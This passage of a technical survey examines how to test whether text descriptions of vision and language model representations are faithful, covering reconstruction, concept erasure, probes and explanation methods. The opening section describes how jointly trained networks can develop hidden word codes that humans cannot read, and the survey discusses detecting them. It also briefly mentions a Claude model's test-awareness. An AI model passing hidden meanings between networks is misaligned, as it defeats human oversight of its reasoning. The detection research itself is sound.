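A verbalizer and a reconstructor that train together can also give words new meanings, because the loss has no term for what a word means in English. Suppose the verbalizer happens to write "Tuesday" slightly more often for striped animals. The reconstructor learns to add stripes to its output when the text contains "Tuesday". Texts with "Tuesday" then produce smaller errors for striped animals, so reinforcement learning makes the word more frequent for them, which strengthens the association. Eventually "Tuesday" reliably transmits stripes between the networks, but a human reader learns nothing about stripes from it.

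Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes by paraphrasing the texts, reordering their points and translating them into French. The reconstruction became only slightly worse, which is good evidence against codes that rely on exact wording or order. But these tests can miss a code made of false statements. If a text used "Tuesday" to stand for stripes, the French translation would still contain the word for Tuesday, and a reconstructor that can process French could still turn it into stripes.

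Dingeto found codes of this kind in small artificial settings where every fact was known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstruction came to depend on false statements. Dingeto detected the codes with a second reconstructor that had never trained on the verbalizer's texts. At the positions that carried codes, 53% to 89% of the claims affected the original reconstructor's output, but only 8% to 23% affected the second one's. True claims still affected the second reconstructor's output.

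For a vision encoder, an independent reconstructor could learn to predict the encoder's vectors from captions written by people. It would then associate "Tuesday" only with what people use the word for. But if the captions of blurred photographs often contain "race", this reconstructor will turn "race" into a vector that encodes motion blur. It can detect a code between two networks, but not a mistake it shares with the describing model because both learned from similar captions.

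### Editing one property

If "striped" in a description comes from stripes in the representation, removing the stripes should remove the word and leave "animal" and "grass" in place. Researchers call such a removal concept erasure. *LEACE (2023)* derives a formula that removes a property linearly while changing the vectors as little as possible. When the correct label $c$ is known for every image (1 for striped, 0 for not striped), the edited vector is

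$$z' = z - \Sigma_{zc}\,\Sigma_{cc}^{+}\,(c - \mathbb{E}[c]).$$

Here $\Sigma_{zc}$ is the covariance between the vector and the label, and $\Sigma_{cc}^{+}$ is one divided by the variance of the label. If a share $p$ of the images is striped, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average vectors of the striped and the other images, this simplifies to

$$z' = z - (c - p)(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

If 20% of the images are striped, each striped image's vector loses 80% of the difference between the two groups' averages, and every other vector gains 20% of it. Both groups then have the same average, so no linear classifier can predict stripes with a lower expected loss than one that ignores the vector. This condition is called linear guardedness.

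One can also switch a property instead of removing it. *MidSteer (2026)* treats both as versions of one problem: erasing makes the covariance with the label zero, and switching reverses its sign. Subtracting twice as much in the formula above reverses the sign. If half of the images are striped, this swaps the average vectors of the striped and unstriped images, so their descriptions should exchange "striped" and "plain".

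To run the test, one passes the original and edited vectors through the same translator and language model, samples many descriptions of each, and counts how often each word appears. A simple score is the change in frequency of the matching words minus the average change for unrelated words. Moving the original vectors the same distance in a random direction shows how much of the change any edit of that size would cause.

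Bazzani and Mossing ran a test of this kind on vectors from a language model, Qwen3-8B. For each of 58 concepts, they computed a direction from pairs of contrasting passages, added it to the vectors in layer 12, and checked whether the verbalizer's text about a later layer mentioned the concept. They excluded xylophones because adding that direction did not make Qwen itself write about xylophones. Without this check, a failed edit could be mistaken for a failure of the verbalizer. The verbalizer was trained on vectors from layer 24, but it named the added concepts more reliably when it received vectors from layer 12 or 18. A test may therefore fail because of the layer the researchers chose to read.

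Editing works well for finding mistakes such as describing motion blur as "race", because the researcher defines the property with labelled images instead of captions. But the labels have to be balanced. If most striped images show zebras on grassland, the difference between the averages for striped and unstriped images also contains grass and the shape of a horse. Erasing that difference may remove "grass" from a faithful description.

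Erasure can also leave information behind. *Erasing the Wrong Thing (2026)* distinguishes guardedness over a whole collection from guardedness within each category of a task. After erasure, striped and plain images can have the same average overall while the averages for striped cats and plain cats still differ. A language model is also not limited to linear classification, so it may use differences that remain when the averages are equal. If the word "striped" still appears in the description after erasure, it may come from the remaining information or from the language prior. BEIT produces 196 vectors per image, and an eraser fitted to patches from all positions together can leave stripes detectable at particular positions.

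An edit can change a description as predicted even if the edited direction has been mislabeled. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues strengthened or weakened what they took to be a Claude model's awareness that it was being tested, the verbalizer's texts mentioned testing more or less often, as expected. Šekrst and Geld object that editing a vector that encodes how artificial a prompt looks would have the same effect. Distinguishing the two would require artificial-looking prompts that are not tests and natural-looking prompts that are.

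### Checking each claim against a probe

A description such as "two striped animals outdoors" contains several claims. One can train a linear probe for each claim on labelled images and compare its output with the description. The score can again be an AUC, the probability that the probe rates a true claim above a false one. Unlike reconstruction, this method tests each claim separately, even one that accounts for little of the feature's variance.

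Probes can also help locate an error. Suppose the language model describes a plush toy as an animal. If the animal probe also classifies the toy as an animal, the encoder probably represents the toy much like a live animal, and the description may still be faithful. If the probe classifies it as not an animal, the vector contains the distinction, and the translator or the language model probably lost it.

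Dingeto tested probes as a check on verbalizers and found that they worked better when the model under study was trained with extra linear classifiers, which rewarded it for keeping chosen content easy to read. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, newly trained probes then rated the verbalizer's true claims above its false ones 96% of the time, compared with 82% without this training. The benefit was larger on texts edited to contain lies while keeping a good reconstruction score. On these texts, the probes separated lies from true claims with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.51 (chance level) without the training.

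This method can't be used on an encoder that must stay unchanged. It could also defeat the purpose of studying BEIT, which would no longer be language-free if it were trained to keep the content of chosen words readable. Even with this training, a new verbalizer stated the chosen content correctly only 44% to 46% of the time, so a verbalizer may fail to state content that a probe can read easily.

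Agreement with a probe can also mislead. A probe for stripes may have learned to detect grassland, and a translator trained on similar photographs may have learned the same association. The language model may also write "striped" only because it has just written "tiger". The probe will agree for nearly every tiger, even though "striped" added no information from the vector. Shirts are a better test, since knowing that something is a shirt doesn't reveal whether it has stripes. A probe also needs labelled examples, so it can't check claims that nobody thought to label.

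### An example that passes one test and fails another

In an invented example, a feature responds only to motion blur. Its activation is the same in all blurred pictures and zero in sharp ones. A translator has learned its captions from sports photographs, and the language model describes the feature as "a race".

For the prediction test, a generator draws races, and 80% of its pictures contain motion blur, compared with 10% of the random photographs. The generated picture activates the feature more than the photograph in $0.8 \times 0.9 = 72\%$ of pairs. Ties make up $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 26\%$ of pairs and count half, so the AUC is 0.85. The table also shows the results when blur and races no longer occur together.

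| Pictures compared with random photographs | Share with motion blur | AUC (invented example) |
|---|---|---|
| Generated from "a race" | 80% | 0.85 |
| Races without blur | 0% | 0.45 |
| Blurred scenes without a race | 100% | 0.95 |

"A race" scores 0.85, which would pass most reasonable thresholds. For the editing test, the researcher takes 100 blurred photographs that don't show a race, such as one of a child on a swing, and has the system describe each one before and after an edit.

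| Representation | Descriptions with "race" (invented) | Descriptions with "blur" (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 70 | 1 |
| Moved in a random direction | 69 | 1 |
| Motion blur erased | 12 | 1 |

The description fails the test because erasing blur removes the word "race" from the descriptions but doesn't change how many contain "blur". A random edit has almost no effect, so the disturbance alone doesn't explain the loss of "race". The encoder represents blur well, but the translator attaches the wrong word to it. A probe for races would also reveal the error, provided its training set included sharp photographs of races and blurred photographs of other scenes.

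### Training verbalizers to invent less

A test can also serve as a training signal. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses one this way for vectors from language models such as Llama 3.1, but does not test vision encoders. Its verbalizer receives the vector of a text's last token and tries to reproduce the text. A translator turns the vector into a soft prompt of 64 vectors for a language model that has frozen original weights and small added layers that are trainable.

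After ordinary training on the source texts, the verbalizer writes eight versions for each vector. A reward ranks them, and further training makes the best version more likely relative to the worst. The reward for a source text $x$ and a reconstruction $\hat x$ is

$$R(x,\hat x) = 0.35\,G + 0.35\,D + 0.30\,A.$$

For $G$ and $D$, another language model answers one question about the gist of the source and one about a detail, using only the reconstruction, and a judge compares the answers with the source. $A$ compares the names and numbers in the two texts. If the source contains the set $S$ and the reconstruction the set $T$, then

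$$A = \frac{2\,|S \cap T|}{|S| + |T|}.$$

If the source mentions Alice, Paris and 2024, and the reconstruction mentions Alice and London, $A$ is $2/5$, or 0.4. Leaving out London would raise it to 0.5, so the reward penalises an invented name. But replacing London with Paris would raise it to 0.8, so guessing a city increases $A$ on average whenever the guess has more than a 25% chance of being right. The detail score $D$ doesn't discourage guessing, since a wrong answer and a refusal both receive zero.

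A Qwen verbalizer's average score for gist and detail in describing vectors from Llama 3.1 rose from 0.389 to 0.624 over four rounds, compared with 0.492 for the best earlier method. The same Qwen judge provided both the rewards and these scores, which may have inflated the gain, but its ratings correlated at about 0.88 with those of two other strong judges.

To measure hallucination, Zhao and colleagues used 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes and asked each system for the patient's name. Three earlier methods invented a name in 87% to 99% of cases. The new system invented one in 10%, gave the right name in only 3%, and usually gave none. Its rate of invented names was already 6% before the preference training, so that training didn't cause the improvement. A more likely cause is that the new system's verbalizer writes its text before anyone asks a question. The earlier methods answer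 directly from the vector, and a question about a name prompts them to supply one.

Preference training also made some answers worse. Accuracy on the patient's sex fell from 96% to 70%, the same accuracy as when the model had no information about the patient. In a separate comparison of rewards on a smaller model, the names-and-numbers score was 0.232 before training and 0.228 after one round with the standard reward. The training made the texts more informative about their subject, but there is little sign that it reduced invented detail.

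Bazzani and Mossing penalised false claims directly. A Claude model compared each of the verbalizer's texts with the input and several likely continuations, and rated its accuracy from 1 to 9. When they used this rating as a reward throughout training, false claims became rarer, but mainly because the texts became vaguer. For an announcement of a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes, a verbalizer trained without the reward placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The version trained with it mentioned only an academic event, "likely university setting". When they used the reward only for the last 50 steps, accuracy improved substantially and vagueness rose only slightly, from 3.2 to 3.6 on their judge's scale, but the verbalizer became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had added to the vectors.

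A vague description may sometimes be the faithful one, though they treat vagueness as a fault. If a vector contains the topic of a text but not the name of the university, "university setting" is as specific as the description should be. The same is true of "small furry animal" for an encoder that doesn't distinguish squirrels from rabbits. Both rewards measure accuracy by comparing the description with the model's input, so a lucky guess is rewarded as much as a detail that the vector contains.

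Hallucination measures for vision systems can also fail to show what a feature contains. SAVERA's captions mention fewer absent objects, but that count compares captions with pictures, so it doesn't show whether DINOv2's vectors contained the objects the captions correctly named.

One could adapt Zhao and colleagues' method to a vision encoder by replacing the source text with a detailed human description of the image, and the names and numbers with objects, colours and counts. To reward faithfulness as well, one could give credit for a correct detail only if a probe can read it from the encoder's vectors. The final test would have to use editing or differently trained probes, because a verbalizer trained with a probe may learn to repeat the probe's mistakes.

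## Does describing a classifier's features explain its decisions?

A description of a vector can be accurate and still give the wrong reason for a decision based on that vector. This matters for classifiers because people usually want to know why a classifier chose "zebra" over "horse". Most of the evidence on this question comes from encoders that have had some contact with language, because classifiers learn from class labels and the language-free form of BEIT does not classify images.

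### Encoded and used

The last layer of a typical classifier computes a score $y_c = w_c \cdot z$ for each class $c$, where $z$ is the image's vector and $w_c$ is a fixed list of weights for the class. The class with the highest score wins. If the vector contains a feature with direction $d$ and strength $a$, removing the feature changes zebra's lead over horse by

$$-a\,(w_{\text{zebra}} - w_{\text{horse}}) \cdot d.$$

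Suppose the zebra score is 3 higher than the horse score, the stripes have strength 2, and the dot product of the weight difference with the stripe direction is also 2. Removing the stripes lowers zebra's lead by 2 × 2 = 4, so the classifier answers "horse". Now suppose the grass direction has the same dot product with the zebra weights as with the horse weights. Removing the grass then doesn't change the lead, even if a linear probe can detect grass perfectly. A description that mentions grass would be faithful to the representation, which encodes it, but wrong as an explanation of this choice, because the classifier doesn't use grass to choose between zebra and horse.

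Testing whether a classifier uses a named property therefore means changing that property and seeing whether the prediction changes. Elazar and colleagues introduced a version of this test in 2021 under the name amnesic probing. They removed properties such as part of speech from the vectors of BERT, a language model, and measured how much its word predictions changed. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. How well a probe could read a property was a poor indicator of how much the predictions depended on it. The same kind of edit can test a description, by checking whether the words change instead of the prediction.

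If removing a property leaves the prediction unchanged, the classifier may still use that property. For example, if smoke and railway tracks are each enough for the answer "steam locomotive", removing one doesn't change the answer, and researchers have to remove both to see that the classifier uses them. Researchers can also edit the picture itself, for example by painting over the tracks. This captures effects in every layer of the network, but the edited picture may look unlike anything the classifier trained on.

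### How TExplain works

TExplain describes what a classifier's representation contains. It is meant to expose shortcuts, which are irrelevant features that happen to accompany a class. In *Learned Visual Features to Textual Explanations*, Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2023) connected a frozen classifier to a frozen language model through a translator. The classifier is a vision transformer (ViT) that computes 577 vectors per image, one for each of 576 patches plus one extra. The translator joins these vectors end to end and passes them through three layers with no nonlinear step, so it is in effect one linear map.

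This map is far larger than LiMBeR's, which applies the same matrix to every patch. With 768 numbers per vector, the list has 443,136 entries, each with its own weights. Even a first layer with only 768 outputs would contain about 340 million weights. A linear map of this size can memorise many associations between pictures and words.

Taghanaki and colleagues trained the translator on 14 million image-caption pairs from COCO, Visual Genome and three web collections. To describe an image, they sample 1,000 sentences from the language model, choosing each word from the smallest set of likely words whose probabilities add up to 95%. They discard rare words and display the rest as a word cloud, with more frequent words in larger type. To describe a whole class, they pool the sentences for all its images.

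The language model can still hallucinate frequent words, like the sandcastle on the beach. This is more likely because every sentence must have 20 to 30 words, while a typical COCO caption has about ten, so the model has to keep generating text after it has used the information in the soft prompt.

The translator also receives vectors that the classifier does not use. A standard ViT computes its class scores from the extra vector alone, so TExplain's words may come from the final vectors of the 576 patches, which do not affect the prediction.

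It is also unclear whether the language model was trained only on text. Taghanaki and colleagues identify it as BERT-base, which learned to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides and needs further training to write sentences from left to right. Neither their 2023 paper nor the workshop version of May 2024, *TExplain*, specifies what that training was or whether it included captioned images. BLIP, a captioning model, has a BERT-based decoder trained on captioned images, and one of its training sets combined the same five collections that TExplain's translator trained on. If TExplain's language model was also trained on captioned images, its results wouldn't be evidence about text-only models.

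### What the faithfulness tests measure

The most informative test is missing from the 2024 version. Taghanaki and colleagues trained an encoder on pictures of cats and dogs after adding a red apple to every cat picture. They then added apples to the test pictures of both animals. TExplain listed "apple" among the frequent words for cats but not for dogs. Captions rarely mention cats and apples together, so the word probably didn't come from the language prior. The result for dogs also shows that TExplain doesn't simply list everything in a picture.

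Their explanation for the dogs is less convincing. They argue that the encoder didn't learn to represent an apple beside a dog because it had never seen the two together. But in training, apples appeared only with cats. A classifier that had learned this shortcut should also react to an apple beside a dog, and might call the dog a cat. They don't report what the classifier predicted for these pictures. They also lack a control, which would be an encoder trained on the same cats without apples and tested on the same pictures. To show that the classifier used the apples, one would also have to remove them from the cat pictures and see whether its answers change.

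Another test uses photographs in which a piece of the background covers the main object. For one photograph of a steam locomotive, the classifier gave the same answer with the locomotive hidden, and TExplain's words included "smoke", "train" and "track". This test comes closest to measuring what the classifier uses, because the unchanged answer shows that the background was enough. But hiding the object shows this without any description. Finding out whether the smoke or the track mattered would require hiding each separately.

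The experiment could in principle measure whether the description is faithful. The word "train" no longer describes the visible picture, but it may correctly report what the representation contains. The language model may also produce "train" because the word often occurs with "track". A useful control would be photographs of tracks for which the classifier stops answering "steam locomotive" once the locomotive is hidden. If "train" is just as frequent in descriptions of those photographs, it probably comes from association.

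Taghanaki and colleagues also found that "water" was more prominent than "fish" in the word cloud for fish, and concluded that the classifier probably relies on water. Word frequency can't show this, because it only measures how readily the language model writes a word. Testing whether the classifier relies on water requires removing the water and measuring how the class score changes.

The 2024 version adds a test in which people rated the output against the image. This measures accuracy rather than faithfulness, because the raters can't see the representation. Having people also rate words produced for a different image of the same class would show how much of the score comes from words that fit the class in general.

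The remaining test applies TExplain to Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Taghanaki and colleagues used COCO captions from categories such as "kitchen" as prompts and generated 100 images for each. They gave TExplain the generator's internal vectors from just before it produces the image, and gave the finished images to BLIP. The words from TExplain and BLIP were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.845 in the 2024 version.

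This too is mainly a test of accuracy, since BLIP describes the finished picture. It also involves no classifier, so it can't show what a classifier uses. The vectors are a compressed form of the picture and contain nearly everything in it. Even if TExplain recovered only "kitchen" from each vector, the language model could add the stoves and cabinets that BLIP finds in most kitchens. The test lacks a control that compares TExplain's words for one kitchen with BLIP's captions for another. If the similarity stayed near 0.845, it would reflect what kitchens have in common.

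### Does a useful repair show a faithful description?

Taghanaki and colleagues also used TExplain to improve a classifier trained on Waterbirds, a dataset whose training images show most waterbirds in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. Classifiers trained on it tend to do badly on the rarer combinations, such as a waterbird on land.

TExplain selected the 29% of training images whose most frequent word was not "bird". The researchers used Grad-CAM to locate the area corresponding to that word, masked it, and trained the classifier further on the masked images. For comparison, they selected and masked the same share of images at random. The table gives the accuracy reported in the 2023 paper, in percent, averaged over three runs.

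| Training | Worst group | All images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0 ± 7.3 | 95.2 ± 0.5 |
| With random masking | 82.3 ± 3.6 | 96.4 ± 0.2 |
| With TExplain's masking | 88.2 ± 2.9 | 96.7 ± 0.6 |

Random masking accounts for 4.3 of the 10.2 points gained on the worst group. The other 5.9 points suggest that TExplain's selection contained useful information, although there were only three runs and the ordinary classifier's accuracy ranged from 72% to 86%.

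In the 2024 version, the repair raised worst-group accuracy from 89.8% to 95.6%, with wide error bars. The ordinary classifier was almost 12 points better than the one in the 2023 paper, a larger difference than the repair had made in that paper. MaskTune, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, reached 95.2% without using any words. It masks the regions that most influence a trained classifier and then trains the classifier further. If a method without descriptions does practically as well, the repair's success is weak evidence that the descriptions were faithful.

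A false description could even produce the same repair. Suppose the translator had learned to describe water as "boat". The word "boat" would select the pictures with water, and if Grad-CAM masked the area that most influenced the classifier, it would remove the water just as it would with the right word. The repair requires a word that occurs with the right pictures, whatever the word means. One could test how much the words contribute by masking the same images with Grad-CAM alone, or by choosing images directly from their background labels.

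In the 2024 version, Taghanaki and colleagues themselves call for checks on bias from the language model. The controls for the language prior would be a good start, because without them we can't tell whether the classifier relies on water or the language model just tends to mention water when it mentions birds.

### Words tied to CLIP

Captions are a poor basis for explaining decisions because they record what people mention, whatever the classifier uses. *Text-to-concept* avoids training on captions by borrowing CLIP's connection between images and text. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, trained a linear map to predict CLIP's vector for an image from another encoder's vector for it:

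$$\min_{W,b}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \lVert W^{\top} f(x) + b - g(x) \rVert^2.$$

Here $f$ is the encoder under study, $g$ is CLIP's image encoder, and the $N$ training images come from ImageNet. Because CLIP's text encoder uses the same space as $g$, one can compare the mapped vector with any phrase, such as "in a tree".

The method works for encoders trained without labels or text. It used such encoders to sort ImageNet photographs into 17 broad categories with 85% accuracy, relying entirely on CLIP for the link to language.

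In *Unlocking Text Capabilities in Vision Models*, Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025) object that the result mostly explains CLIP, since the map learns to imitate CLIP's vectors. However, most of the mapped encoders recognised colours better than the CLIP model did, so the map must have preserved some colour information from the original encoders. This is evidence against the strongest form of the objection.

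But the map can also add content. Minimising the squared error makes it predict roughly the average CLIP vector of all images that the encoder represents alike. If the encoder represents only "beach" and 30% of the beach pictures contain a sandcastle, every mapped beach vector will contain some of CLIP's sandcastle direction. This association comes from the images and doesn't require captions.

Moayeri and colleagues also turned vectors into words with ZeroCap, a system that uses CLIP to guide a frozen GPT-2. They gave it a classifier's weights $w_c$ for each ImageNet class and had it write one word. People judged the word relevant to pictures of the class in 92% to 95% of cases, depending on the classifier. Describing these weights has an advantage over describing everything in an image's representation, because the classifier uses the weights to decide. However, a relevant word for the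 zebra weights could be "zebra", which doesn't explain the decision. When faithfulness to the classifier matters, Moayeri and colleagues suggest training the map on the classifier's own predictions.

### Words tied to the classifier's weights and outputs

In *Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2025) start from the class weights instead of CLIP's vectors. They give each class name to a text encoder that never trained on images, and train a small network to turn the result into the classifier's weights for that class. Training on only 1,000 names takes about ten seconds. The network can then turn any text into a vector to compare with an image's vector, as though the text were a new class.

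They tested this by leaving 100 classes out of training. With a ResNet-50 classifier, the system chose the right class for 50.9% of images when the options were limited to the new classes, but for 33.3% when they included all 1,000. For a version of BEIT fine-tuned on labels, accuracy fell from 54.1% to 10.8%. As in the captioning experiments with held-out concepts, the system favored familiar names over unfamiliar ones.

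To write an explanation, the method keeps GPT-2 frozen and adjusts a set of added vectors separately for each image, so that GPT-2 is more likely to produce words whose mapped vectors are close to the image's. This produces several candidate sentences, and the one with the highest CLIPScore becomes the explanation. The final choice therefore depends on a model trained on images and text, and on how well the sentence fits the picture, regardless of which features the classifier used.

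Sammani and Deligiannis then use CLIPScore, which favours their method, as one measure of faithfulness. Their method scores 30.6 for ResNet-50, compared with about 28.5 for systems trained on a dataset of example explanations. One of those systems scores 28.53 for all five classifiers in the comparison. Its sentences apparently depend very little on the classifier, and CLIPScore doesn't penalise this.

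Another of their measures does involve the classifier. They generate a picture from each explanation and use cosine similarity to compare the classifier's vector for that picture with its vector for the original. The new method has no advantage on this measure. It scores 0.708 for ResNet-50, where the other systems score between 0.703 and 0.710, and 0.314 for a fine-tuned DINOv2, where the others score between 0.354 and 0.362. The researchers call the measure suboptimal because cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, but their own method also relies on cosine similarity.

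Their leading example is a turtle that ResNet-50 mistook for a volcano. The explanation mentions fire, lava flows and a bright red glow, and they conclude that the classifier is sensitive to changes in colour. This may be right, but GPT-2 could also have written "lava" because "volcano" came before it. Changing the colour of the picture and classifying it again would show whether colour affects the decision.

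Closeness to the image's vector also shows only that a property is present, not that it affected the classifier's decision. If the image's vector contains a text's mapped vector $v$ with strength $a$, that component adds $a\,(v \cdot w_c)$ to the score of class $c$, where $w_c$ is the class's weight vector. An explanation has to account for both $a$ and $v \cdot w_c$, but the sentence-writing method uses only how well the text matches the image.

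The method in *Unlocking Text Capabilities in Vision Models* works in the opposite direction and maps the image's vector into the space of a text encoder. For each image, the original classifier gives class $i$ a probability $o_i$. The mapped vector has a similarity $s_i$ to the encoded name of that class. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i o_i \log \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

so the new scores reproduce the classifier's own probabilities, including its mistakes. No labels or captions are needed for this step.

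Sammani and colleagues then rebuild the classifier as a sum over 20,000 common English words. If $\tilde z$ is the mapped image vector, $c_i$ the vector of a word and $u_k$ the vector of a class name, the word contributes

$$(\tilde z \cdot c_i)\,(c_i \cdot u_k)$$

to the score of class $k$. A word with a similarity of 0.3 to the image and 0.5 to the class name contributes 0.15. The researchers remove class names, their synonyms and broader categories from the list, so that "shark" can't explain "tiger shark".

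These contributions are exact for the rebuilt classifier, but the original may have reached the same answer for other reasons. The second factor comes entirely from the text encoder. It gives "smoke" weight for "steam locomotive" because the two are related in text, whether or not the classifier learned to use smoke.

A classifier's decisions are hardest to explain when they rely on a shortcut that language doesn't suggest. Suppose a classifier calls every picture with an apple a cat. Training moves the mapped vectors of these pictures towards the word "cat", since the classifier's output is the only target. The explanation might then mention whiskers and fur but not the apple. A classifier with 1,000 classes provides more detailed probabilities, which may reduce this problem, but matching them doesn't guarantee that the explanation gives the right cause.

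| Method | What the trained part learns from | Other parts that learned from language | Link to the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| TExplain | 14 million captioned images | BERT-based decoder | None |
| Moayeri and colleagues | ImageNet images and CLIP's vectors | CLIP; GPT-2 for writing | Class weights, when these are the input |
| Sammani and Deligiannis | 1,000 class names and the class weights | Text encoder, GPT-2, CLIP | Class weights |
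| Sammani and colleagues | ImageNet images, class names and the classifier's outputs | Text encoder; GPT-2 for writing | Output probabilities |

### Starting from the decision

A more direct approach is to find out what influences the prediction before using a language model. Wojciechowski, Lango and Dusek (2024), in *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, first identify a classifier's influential neurons and the image areas where they are active. They put this information in a structured description, which a language model only has to turn into sentences. This leaves the language model less room to add its own reasons, though each neuron still needs a correct label.

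*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, 2026) likewise isolates the features that matter most for the prediction, then translates them into text. The method uses sparse autoencoders and applies to classifiers trained only on images, without retraining them.

The resulting words are still hard to test. Yamauchi notes that covering part of a picture may not distinguish explanations that refer to the same area, such as a cat's body and its stripes. Covering the cat removes both. Erasing the stripes from the classifier's vectors but leaving the rest of the cat could separate the two explanations, if the labelled images used for the edit are balanced.
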